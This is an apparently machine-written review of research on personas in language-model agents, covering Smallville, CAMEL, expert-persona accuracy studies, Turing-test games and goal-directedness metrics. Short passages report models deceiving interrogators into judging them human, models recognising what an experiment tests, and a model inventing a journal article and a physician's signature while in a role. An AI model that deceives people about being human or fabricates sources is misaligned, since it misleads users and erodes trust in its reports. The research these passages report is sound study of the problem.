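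With retrieval alone, when an interviewer asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he named his dorm neighbour Wolfgang, because his memory stream contained many brief encounters with Wolfgang. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gave the model the latest 100 entries and prompted it for general questions they could answer. The program then retrieved memories for each question, had the model draw conclusions that cited particular entries, and stored the conclusions as new memories. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. With such conclusions available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

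The second problem was repetition. When given Klaus's background and the time of day, a model had him eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. Planning prevents this. The model first drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then divides the blocks into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The program stores the plan in the memory stream and can retrieve it along with everything else there.

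Characters in the town received goals as if they were their own thoughts. A user who spoke as John's "inner voice" told him to run for mayor against his neighbour Sam Moore, and John decided to run and told his family. Isabella began with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café. Both are goal instructions in the sense used earlier, even though they read like part of the persona.

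### Human ratings and two days in the town

After two simulated days, Park and colleagues tested the design by asking the characters questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" The complete program and three versions with parts switched off each generated answers. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of a character's life also wrote answers in that character's voice. One hundred participants ranked the five sets of answers by believability, and a rating system from multiplayer games converted the rankings into scores.

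| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers in the character's voice | 22.95 |
| No memory stream, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. Park and colleagues also report a gap of eight standard deviations between the best and the worst version. Those standard deviations describe the uncertainty of each rating and shrink as more comparisons come in, so the figure is a poor measure of how big the difference looked to a participant. Each crowdworker was playing a stranger, and the paper does not present the workers as the best that people can do, so their fourth place does not show that the agents were more humanlike than people.

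The experiment gives good evidence that memory, reflection and planning make a character's answers more believable. It cannot measure how much the persona contributes, because no version removed the identity paragraph while keeping the stream of experiences. A character called Resident 14, with no past before the simulation began, might have collected memories and made plans just as well.

The more famous result comes from the two days in the town. At the start only Isabella knew about her party, and by the end 13 of the 25 characters did. Knowledge of Sam's candidacy spread from one character to eight. Park and colleagues checked each claim of knowledge against the memory stream and found the conversation it came from. Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests and decorating the café. Maria, whose description mentions a crush on Klaus, invited him. Five of the twelve invited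 characters came. Of the seven who stayed away, three, including a painter preparing a show, said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Expressing interest and then not going is believable behaviour in a neighbour, although it would count against an agent in a test of goal-directedness.

Some of the errors reveal the chat model behind the characters. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended conversations by saying it had been good to talk to him. Isabella accepted almost every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and later said that she was very interested in literature, an early example of persona drift. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions made all the characters too polite and cooperative. If so, every resident kept part of the Assistant persona, and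 their reluctance to say no probably helped the party invitation spread. A character's name could also bring in unrelated knowledge, as when Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

### Paired roles and explicit beliefs

Other designs use a persona to divide labour. In March 2023, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, paired two chat models so that they could finish a task without a human in the conversation. A person supplies an idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A third model turns the idea into a specific task. The trader, or "AI user", then gives instructions, and the programmer, or "AI assistant", carries them out. If M is the conversation so far, each round has two steps:

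instruction = U(M), solution = A(M, instruction)

Here U and A are chat models with different system prompts. The occupation takes up only a few words of each prompt, and most of the text sets rules for the conversation, including "Never flip roles!", a fixed format for answers and a condition for stopping. Li and colleagues needed these rules because in early trials the assistant began giving instructions, merely repeated the user's instructions, promised work without doing it, or got stuck in endless exchanges with the user.

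Human judges and GPT-4 preferred the resulting solutions to those that gpt-3.5-turbo wrote in a single attempt. The pair also had a more specific task and many more turns to work on it, so the comparison supports the whole procedure but does not show whether calling one model a stock trader mattered. The role of giving instructions may have mattered more, and a prompt can assign that role without mentioning a profession.

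In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) use the belief-desire-intention design, an older idea from agent research in which a program tracks what an agent believes, wants and has committed to doing. They had a language model derive 1,000 personas from blog posts, each with a narrative and a list of facts about occupation, personality, values, interests and experiences. A protagonist with one of these personas enters a scene with two or three supporting characters. After each round, the program updates the protagonist's beliefs about its own identity and motives and about the other characters and the situation. For the supporting characters, it updates only their beliefs about the surroundings, which keeps them stable while the protagonist develops. A separate "environment agent" decides who is most affected by an action and should respond.

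Shi and colleagues built this system to compare models. Three model judges score each performance on eight criteria, such as emotional expression and behavioural coherence. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.90 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 3.09, so the same kind of persona and scaffold yields better acting with a stronger model. The scores of individual models need some caution because Qwen3-32B, which averaged 3.81, also played all the supporting characters and was one of the judges. Staying in character is also fairly easy in this test, because the environment agent writes each scene to suit the protagonist's background and ends it once most aspects of the persona have come up.

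### How much detail a persona should carry

John Lin's paragraph is short, and a longer one might make him more lifelike. The best support for this comes from simulations of real people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) created agents to simulate more than 1,000 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for two hours, and the agents drew on the transcripts and on survey answers. Two weeks later, the participants took a follow-up module that measured how consistent their own answers were. This consistency sets a realistic ceiling on an agent's accuracy, because people do not answer surveys the same way twice.

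On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the interview-based agents reached 85% of the participants' own consistency, according to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). If a participant gave the same answers 80% of the time when asked again, for example, her agent would get 68% right. *InterviewSim* (2026), which builds on the method, cites the same work as evidence that agents based on interviews reproduce attitudes significantly better than agents based on demographic descriptions alone.

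Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found what looks like the opposite. They started with personas that had only an age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. At each stage they asked the model questions about taste and opinion, averaged its internal activations over the answers, and measured how far apart the personas were. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the mean distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to less than 6 for the most detailed. The results were similar in two other models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this "persona manifold collapse", and their checks suggest that longer prompts or changes of wording do not fully explain it.

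The study also compared predictions with real outcomes, which matters because distances between activations could shrink without affecting behaviour. In marketing tasks, average accuracy was 61.80% with personas that gave only an age and a gender, 52.66% with detailed customer profiles written by a program, and 50.74% with detailed profiles written by experts. The models also failed to preserve disagreements between real groups. On ratings of how likeable a website is, the correlation between human disagreement and GPT-4o's simulated disagreement was −0.37, so groups that differed more in reality tended to differ less in the simulation.

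The two results conflict only if all detail is of the same kind. Two hours of a person's own words contain evidence about how that person will answer other questions. A biography that a program invents from an age and a gender contains no such evidence. If Y stands for a real person's answers, D for the demographic facts and B for a biography generated from D alone, information theory gives

I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; D)

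where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. The biography can make the person more vivid, but it cannot make the answers more predictable, and each added hobby gives the model another chance to fall back on a stereotype. Profiles written by experts may contain real knowledge about customers, so the inequality does not explain their poor result. Perhaps they describe the customer a company hopes for.

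The studies also measured different things. An agent can match one person's answers well even if its activations lie close to those of other agents. A direct test would use the same people and questions throughout, and compare agents prompted with the person's own interview, an invented biography of equal length, and a stranger's interview. If the stranger's interview helped almost as much as the person's own, the benefit would come from the realistic text in the prompt.

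Individual detail also matters less when the aim is to predict a population. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a system that uses no interviews. On new questions from survey families in its training data, about 4.5% of its simulated answers, on average, would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics.

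An invented character such as Vos doesn't have to match a real person, so her parents' bakery is worth including in the prompt if it makes her talk or act in a way the designer wants.

### What a believable scene can prove

A successful demonstration shows that a particular combination of model, prompt, scaffold and human help can produce the result, but it may be much less informative about which part was responsible. In *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, Van Buren (2023) had GPT-4 write a dialogue in which the physicists Richard Feynman and "Elly" Noether analyse an experiment on light that was too recent for the model's training data. A plain one-line request had produced a vague reply, whereas the dialogue produced equations and eventually code whose plot matched the published result, apart from the exact values of some parameters.

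However, the scene already explained the central idea and had Feynman begin the calculation. Van Buren then typed Noether's interventions himself. He had Noether notice an error with the square of a complex function, propose looking at frequencies, ask what happens if the slit stays open longer, and request a plot. The same hints might have worked just as well without the famous names. Van Buren was also a scientist who could recognise when the work was going wrong.

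The results in a town of 25 characters can also depend on the environment. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that collective outcomes often depend on who sees what, in which order agents act, and what the rules allow. In Smallville, characters only noticed events within a set distance, so the spread of news about the party depended partly on who visited the café. Some characters walked into an occupied dorm bathroom because they thought it was a shared one. Park and colleagues suggest relabelling it a "one-person bathroom", which would change the characters' behaviour without changing their personas.

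Li and Tao also criticise validation by demonstration, in which researchers present a few selected transcripts and rarely report how much the outcome varies between runs. An agent may sound like a voter but make choices through a process no voter uses. This matters little in a game but a great deal when predicting how voters would respond to a new rule, because the simulated response could be an artifact of the wording.

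*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) systematically audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six criteria. The table also lists its results for open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Smallville. That category has only ten studies, some with missing information.

| Criterion | Requirement | All studies that met it | Open-ended societies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85.4% | 100% |
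| Interaction | Agents respond to what others actually do | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a lasting state | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not dictate the outcome | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | The model cannot tell what the experiment tests | 37.7% | 87.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on real people | 36.1% | 0% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The failures are concentrated in the last three rows, which concern how researchers interpret a simulation more than how they build its agents. One study of fake news, for instance, used agents prompted to "demonstrate confirmation bias", so it is a poor test of whether agents would develop that bias on their own. Similarly, Isabella's organising a party is not evidence of spontaneous social behaviour, because her starting memories contained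 the plan. The spread of the invitations is better evidence, although much of it may have come from the underlying model's tendency to cooperate.

As models improve, it gets harder to keep them unaware of an experiment's purpose. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose from the instructions in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot. A model that recognises a famous experiment might reproduce the textbook result, whatever its persona. Recognition alone does not prove that this happened, but when the researchers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

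### Agents on Moltbook

Smallville was a closed town with characters written by its builders. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that opened in late January 2026, let researchers observe agents that many different people had deployed. Agents post, comment and vote there, while humans are supposed to only watch. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) records that the site reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the later total at over two million. Li and Tao mention reports of governance structures, token economies and a religion among the agents.

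Closer studies disagree on how social this activity was. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that, much like people, they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which examined the structure of the exchanges, is more sceptical. It suggests either that the site is largely a shallow imitation of human social media, with little sustained exchange, or that the agents' social behaviour takes forms very different from human conversation.

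Both could be right, since an agent can copy a community's style without returning to a conversation. The role of the personas is harder to determine, because readers cannot tell from a post which model wrote it, what persona the owner assigned, or whether the owner had requested that post. Agents that share a model may also sound alike from the start, which would be easy to mistake for a shared norm. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the agents' system prompts and a way to change the persona while keeping the model, memory and website the same.

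## Experiments that compare the same model with and without a persona

The Smallville experiment did not isolate the effect of the personas. A more direct method is to give one model the same task twice and change only the text about who it is. Researchers who did this found large effects on how human a model seems. The effects on accuracy were mostly small, and whether a persona raised or lowered it varied between models and tasks.

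### Passing as human

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 284 people: 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The interrogator chatted with the human and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. A program delayed the model's messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing. Over 1,023 games, Jones and Bergen counted how often interrogators chose the machine, which they call its win rate. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

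Two of the models each played with two different prompts. The prompt without a persona included the sentence "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human", along with the rules of the game, a description of the screen and recent news. The persona prompt had the same goal and the same kind of background information, but added that the model was a 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture and was a bit nerdy, introverted and always relaxed. It also specified that this person usually typed fewer than five words at a time, used some slang, and left out full stops and apostrophes.

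| Witness | Prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |

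The persona text raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. Both versions included the goal instruction, so it cannot explain the difference. With the persona, both undergraduates and Prolific workers chose GPT-4.5 over the real human significantly more than half the time. Without it, the undergraduates could usually tell both models from a fellow student. The Prolific workers were less reliable, and neither model's win rate among them was significantly below 50% even without a persona, but each model played only 70 to 76 of these games, too few to rule out a moderate disadvantage.

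Jones and Bergen chose the persona because it performed best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. The main games used new participants, so this selection should not have inflated the 73%. But a randomly chosen biography might help much less than this one, and a badly chosen one could give the model away.

The persona text also mixes a character with a set of typing rules, and either could have produced the gain. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Most games involved small talk, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of them. One interrogator wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes," where A was GPT-4.5 with the persona. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators seem to have compared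 the witnesses with their idea of how a chatbot talks, so almost any departure from the polite Assistant persona might help a model pass as human.

Jones and Bergen consider whether the models passed by using superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary. They argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because in each game the model had to seem more human than an actual person. The argument is convincing about conversational ability, since a program that could not follow the conversation would lose however it typed. But the models had this ability under both prompts, so it does not explain why the persona helped. The experiment did not test a prompt that kept the typing rules but removed the 19-year-old's age, interests and temperament, so it cannot show whether those traits matter.

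Jones and Bergen also ask whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt. They call this "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train a model to behave this way by default. That is reasonable if the question is whether machines can pass as human. The distinction matters more to someone deciding what to put in a prompt, because a few punctuation rules are much easier to write and maintain than a life story.

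### Expert personas and correct answers

The Turing test persona describes the kind of output that will succeed. The sentence "You are a mathematician" contains no mathematics, so it is less obvious why it should help a model solve an equation.

In an early study, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong and colleagues (2023) assigned a model a role, such as a mathematics teacher, and had it accept the role in character. They then placed this short exchange before each test question. They found that models answered better with the exchange, and argued that the role triggered step-by-step reasoning. Chat models at the time often went straight to an answer unless the user asked for the steps. If this explanation is correct, a plain request for reasoning might have improved the answers about as much. A reasoning model already writes out its steps, so a role can add little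 in this way.

Later studies were less encouraging. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. Citing the same study, Oh and colleagues add that automatic methods for choosing the best role often did no better than choosing at random. Basil and colleagues (2025) summarised their result in a subtitle, *Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported drops in performance of almost 30 percentage points from irrelevant details in a persona. The bakery in Hanneke Vos's biography is one such detail.

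A persona can help on some questions and hurt on others even when its average effect is near zero. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Persona Is a Double-Edged Sword*, try to take advantage of this by having the model answer once with a persona and once without, then having a language model choose between the two answers. This takes at least twice as much computation as answering once, and it depends on the language model choosing the better answer.

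Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, propose that the effect of a persona depends on the type of task. They wrote twelve personas at three levels of detail. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest this is because models learn facts in pre-training but learn to follow a role in post-training, so a persona may push the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

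Another comparison covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each given the expert persona that matched the subject. The last column of the table gives the average over all twelve personas, most of which are unrelated to the question.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, default prompt | Matching expert | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
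| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

All five models did worse with the matching expert persona than with no persona. The matching expert was also hardly better than an average persona, and in two models it was slightly worse. If the persona worked by drawing out relevant knowledge, the matching expert should have had a clear advantage.

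The two largest drops may instead have occurred because the model stopped answering in the format that the scoring program expected. In the social sciences, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. One sentence about expertise seems unlikely to make a model forget so much of a subject. If the format was the cause, the drop would still matter to anyone who relies on such a program, but it would be weak evidence about what the model knows.

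The measured effect of a persona also depends on the baseline. Here, "without a persona" means with the model's default system prompt, which is itself a kind of instruction. When Hu and colleagues left the system prompt empty, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.0%, a bigger drop than the matching expert persona caused in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral or R1-Llama. A study with an empty prompt as its baseline could therefore find a smaller penalty for a persona, or perhaps a benefit, in the same model.

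Personas had mixed effects on written tasks. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which a model judge grades answers from 1 to 10. Detailed expert personas raised the grades for extracting information from a text (by 0.65) and for science questions (by 0.60), but lowered them for coding (by 0.65) and slightly for mathematics. In one case, Mistral-7B had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly excluded only a double one, leaving 35 of 36 outcomes. With a mathematics expert persona, it added 3 and 6 and got nine outcomes. In a writing task, however, the persona turned a vague email to a supervisor into a structured one with three specific questions.

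The clearest benefit came from a "Safety Monitor" persona, which raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on the JailbreakBench benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. But the persona's name implies the goal, so a plain instruction to refuse such requests might have worked just as well.

Two of the models, R1-Llama and R1-Qwen, had learned to reason from the outputs of a larger reasoning model. On MT-Bench, every persona raised both models' average grades in reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues conclude that the additional text in the prompt led the models to reason more, and that the expertise it described was largely irrelevant. This resembles Kong and colleagues' explanation, except that here a writer or critic persona had the same effect as a mathematician persona.

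### A reported gain of 12 to 44%

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and claim that expert roles yield 12 to 44% higher accuracy. Their prompt assigned a role, such as mathematician or physician, and told the model to use that expertise to think step by step. They compared it with the bare question and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The second comparison is more informative because both prompts ask for reasoning and only one assigns a role.

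The 44-point difference comes from one model on one test. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer choices, Gemma3-12b scored 23.2% with the step-by-step request and 67.3% with the role. Random guessing would score 20%. The same model solved more than 85% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K without any role, so its 23.2% is unlikely to reflect its actual ability at algebra.

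A simpler explanation may be that the scoring program misread some answers. It looked for the first text that fitted the expected form of an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. If a solution began with "A train leaves the station", the program might have read the first word as answer A. Khan and colleagues did not analyse the errors, so this is a guess, but the model's other results are consistent with it. On OpenBookQA, a test of everyday science knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 32.8% when the researchers added only the request to think step by step. With the role it scored 51.4%, which is about 19 points higher than with the step-by-step request but 34 points lower than without either addition.

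It is fairer to compare each model's result with the better of its two baselines. By this measure, the median change on AQuA-RAT was a gain of 2.2 points. Five of the 20 models did worse with a role, and the largest gain after Gemma's was 9.5 points. On GSM8K, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.1. Khan and colleagues report a gain of nearly 9 points on GSM8K for Mistral-7b, but that is relative to the bare question. Asking the model to think step by step produced almost all of that gain, and the role added half a point.

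Even these small gains are probably too high, because the tables show only the best combination of role and position in the prompt for each model and test. The open-weight models had at least six combinations, two roles in each of three positions. Suppose that six equally good prompts each have a true accuracy of 60% on a test of 254 questions, which fits the published AQuA-RAT percentages. The standard error of each score would be

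√(0.6 × 0.4 / 254) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

If the six scores varied independently, the best would on average be about 1.27 standard errors too high, or nearly 4 points. The scores are correlated because every prompt was tested on the same questions, so the bias is smaller, but it could still account for much of a 2.2-point median gain. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by choosing their persona in one study and measuring its effect in another.

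Some evidence suggests that adding a role helps modestly. In a smaller test with six models, Khan and colleagues added a role without asking for step-by-step reasoning. All six models improved on TriviaQA's trivia questions, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, but results on AQuA-RAT and OpenBookQA were mixed. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered all six models' scores on all three tests, although the original prompts had an advantage because they were the best of several.

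Unsuitable roles could lower scores far more. In the role of a poet, GPT-4o-mini fell from 78.7% to 20.1% on AQuA-RAT, and Gemma2-9b fell from 55.5% to 3.9%. Gemma2-9b's score is far below what guessing would give, so the model was probably not choosing an answer at all. But in the role of a politician, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.5%, slightly more than with its best expert role.

### Expert depth and instruction-following in real requests

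People who tell a chatbot to act as a doctor or a professor seldom follow up with a multiple-choice question. They are more likely to want feedback, an analysis or a document. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, built their experiment from such requests:

1. They searched two public collections of chat logs for users who had assigned a role and then requested a substantial piece of work.
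2. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and discarded tasks that made no sense without it.
3. They added the same one to three checkable rules to both versions, such as a ban on commas, a fixed number of sentences or an exact closing phrase.
4. A second model played the user and continued each conversation, up to a total of five exchanges.
5. A program checked the rules. A model judge graded the rest with a list of yes-or-no questions, which it had written from the version without the role.

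The judge's grading criteria include expert depth (whether the answer weighs trade-offs and unusual cases as a specialist would), procedural fidelity (whether the plan, code or document is complete and usable) and non-fabrication (whether the answer avoids unsupported statistics, names and citations). In the table, a 20-point change in these grades equals one step on the judge's scale from 1 to 5.

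| Model | Answers that followed every rule, without → with role | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 |
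| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 |

#### The cost in instruction-following

All eight models followed the rules less often with a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. This is the most reliable result in the study, because a program can check compliance, for example by counting commas, without judging quality. With a role, the odds of satisfying a rule were about an eighth of the odds without one. This ratio hardly changed when Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length (0.124 before, 0.127 after), so longer answers do not explain the drop.

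In one example, a user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. When given the role of an analyst, it failed. It began "As an analyst, I will provide a regular expression", explained the pattern, and used four commas in total. It also pointed out that the pattern contained no commas, as if the ban applied only to the code. The role seems to have led the model to explain its answer as a professional would, which conflicted with the rule.

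This also fits the finding that compliance fell more for rules that apply throughout an answer, such as required or forbidden words and length limits, than for rules about its outer structure, such as a title or section labels. A scaffold that needs only a recognisable label around each action should therefore be less affected. But if the program expects Hanneke Vos to reply with only "order a test", a friendly sentence before the order could stop it from going through.

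The models in the table followed all the rules in 75% to 89% of cases without a role, but in only 52% to 60% with one. The narrower range with a role is puzzling, because such different models might be expected to stay further apart. Adding the role may have made certain requests difficult for any model. If so, the size of the drop would depend heavily on which rules and roles a study combines.

#### Gains in expert depth

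The effect of personas varied by model in Ji and colleagues' results. Expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models, by much less in GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and hardly at all in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, where the changes were not statistically significant. Claude's procedural fidelity fell. Ji and colleagues state in their abstract that personas improve both measures "across eight models", but the average gain is large partly because half of the models are Qwen models, which gained most.

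The gains can be substantial in individual cases. One user wanted a framework with code for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, a model described a generic prediction program. With only the words "as a data scientist" added, it proposed a technique for handling the small number of septic patients in the data and warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard sepsis treatment, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The grade for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

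Some of the increase comes from longer answers. In the Qwen models, expert depth rose by 0.97 on the five-point scale overall, but by 0.46 among pairs of similar length. Ji and colleagues rightly treat length as part of how the persona works, since the persona makes the answers longer, but a user who wants more detail could also ask for it without using a persona.

The estimate also depends on the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, which was itself one of the models tested. Four judges graded the same 200 pairs of Qwen's answers. The gain in depth was 0.28 to 0.37 in the grades from Qwen, Gemini and GPT-5.4, but only 0.05 in those from Claude Opus 4.8. All four sets of grades showed a gain of about half a step in procedural fidelity. With the role, answers had slightly more correct content according to Qwen and Gemini, and slightly less according to GPT-5.4 and Claude. Three human annotators agreed with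 the main judge about as well as with one another, and the agreement was especially close for depth. This supports using the grades to measure how expert an answer looks, but the judge did not look anything up, so an answer that looks expert can still be wrong.

The evidence on fabrication is weaker than the abstract suggests. The changes were small, two models improved slightly, and in the Qwen models the decline disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. In direct comparisons, however, the judge preferred the answer without a role on this criterion for all six models with available results, so longer expert answers may be slightly more likely to include unsupported details. Fabrication can be serious in individual cases. Without a role, one model refused to write a medical case study with references to images that did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study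 and later added an invented journal article and the signature of an invented physician.

Another example in the paper resembles the case of Vos. The user asked for a short emergency guideline on heart failure, without commas. When told to act as a cardiologist, the model gave more specialised advice, but it also invented a reference and broke the formatting rules. A prompt that asked for "specialist detail, including exceptions and trade-offs" might have produced the same advice without the role. The experiment did not include such a prompt, so it measures the effect of adding a role but cannot show that the role was necessary.

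### Whether training on verifiable answers weakens persona effects

If personas mainly change how a model approaches a problem, then training that rewards only correct answers might make it less sensitive to them. To measure this, Oh and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best:

stability = lowest accuracy / highest accuracy

A stability of 1 means the persona makes no difference. Among released models, the Qwen3 family was more stable on two mathematics tests than the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Qwen3-32B had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the smaller Qwen3 models had learned from larger models that had also gone through it. But the families differ in many other ways, so this training may not explain the difference in stability. Stability also depends on the test's difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B had a stability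 of 0.956 on GSM8K, where it does well, but 0.619 on the harder MATH500.

Oh and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and tested it with personas it had not seen. Standard training with verifiable rewards barely changed the model's stability on GSM8K (from 0.956 to 0.959) and raised it modestly on MATH500 (to 0.675). Stability on easy programming tasks fell from 0.741 to 0.721. These results are much weaker evidence than the comparison between model families.

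Training worked better when each problem came with a randomly chosen persona. Stability on MATH500 rose to 0.818, mostly because accuracy with the worst persona was 41.0%, compared with 34.0% after standard training. Accuracy with the best persona was one percentage point lower than after standard training.

Their mathematical model explains why the weakest personas should gain most. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability μ under some persona before training. If training includes that persona and reaches its theoretical optimum, the probability becomes

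α = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

where k is greater than 1 and grows as developers allow the model to move further from its original behaviour. With k = 10, for example, a persona at 30% would rise to 81% and one at 50% to 91%, so the stability would increase from 0.60 to 0.89. A persona under which the model never succeeds stays at zero, because training then has no correct answers to reinforce. Standard training comes with no such guarantee for personas that the model meets only afterwards, which fits its smaller improvement.

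The results so far concern accuracy on problems with one correct answer, and a model whose accuracy is stable across personas may still change how it answers. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5 models showed the largest gains in expert depth but lost 25 to 29 points in instruction-following, even though they are the successors to the most stable family in Oh and colleagues' comparison. A model may solve an equation equally well when playing a carpenter or a physicist and still break a rule about commas when it explains the solution.

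## Experiments on whether models pursue and choose goals

An agent playing Hanneke Vos may fail to get her patient tested within a week because it misunderstood the booking system, or because it understood the system but settled for the first free slot. Both failures lower the success rate equally, so researchers who want to measure goal-directedness have to measure ability separately.

### Goal-directedness as a share of ability

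Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it should achieve if it used its abilities in full:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of capability − random return)

The return is the model's average score on a task, and the random return is the average score from choosing at random. A model gets 1 if it uses its full ability, 0 if it does only as well as chance, and a negative value if it does worse. A value above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's ability.

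In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one any number of times. The readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the instructions state that repeated measurements give a better estimate. With one reading of each block, a model would rank an 8.5 cm block above a 9 cm block about 34% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each would reduce this error rate to about 11%.

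Everitt and colleagues estimate the return at full use of capability in four steps:

1. They give the model a smaller job, estimating the height of a single block, and record its errors.
2. A program takes the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and adds errors drawn at random from that record.
3. The program picks the two blocks with the highest estimates and notes how tall a tower they really make.
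4. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the average.

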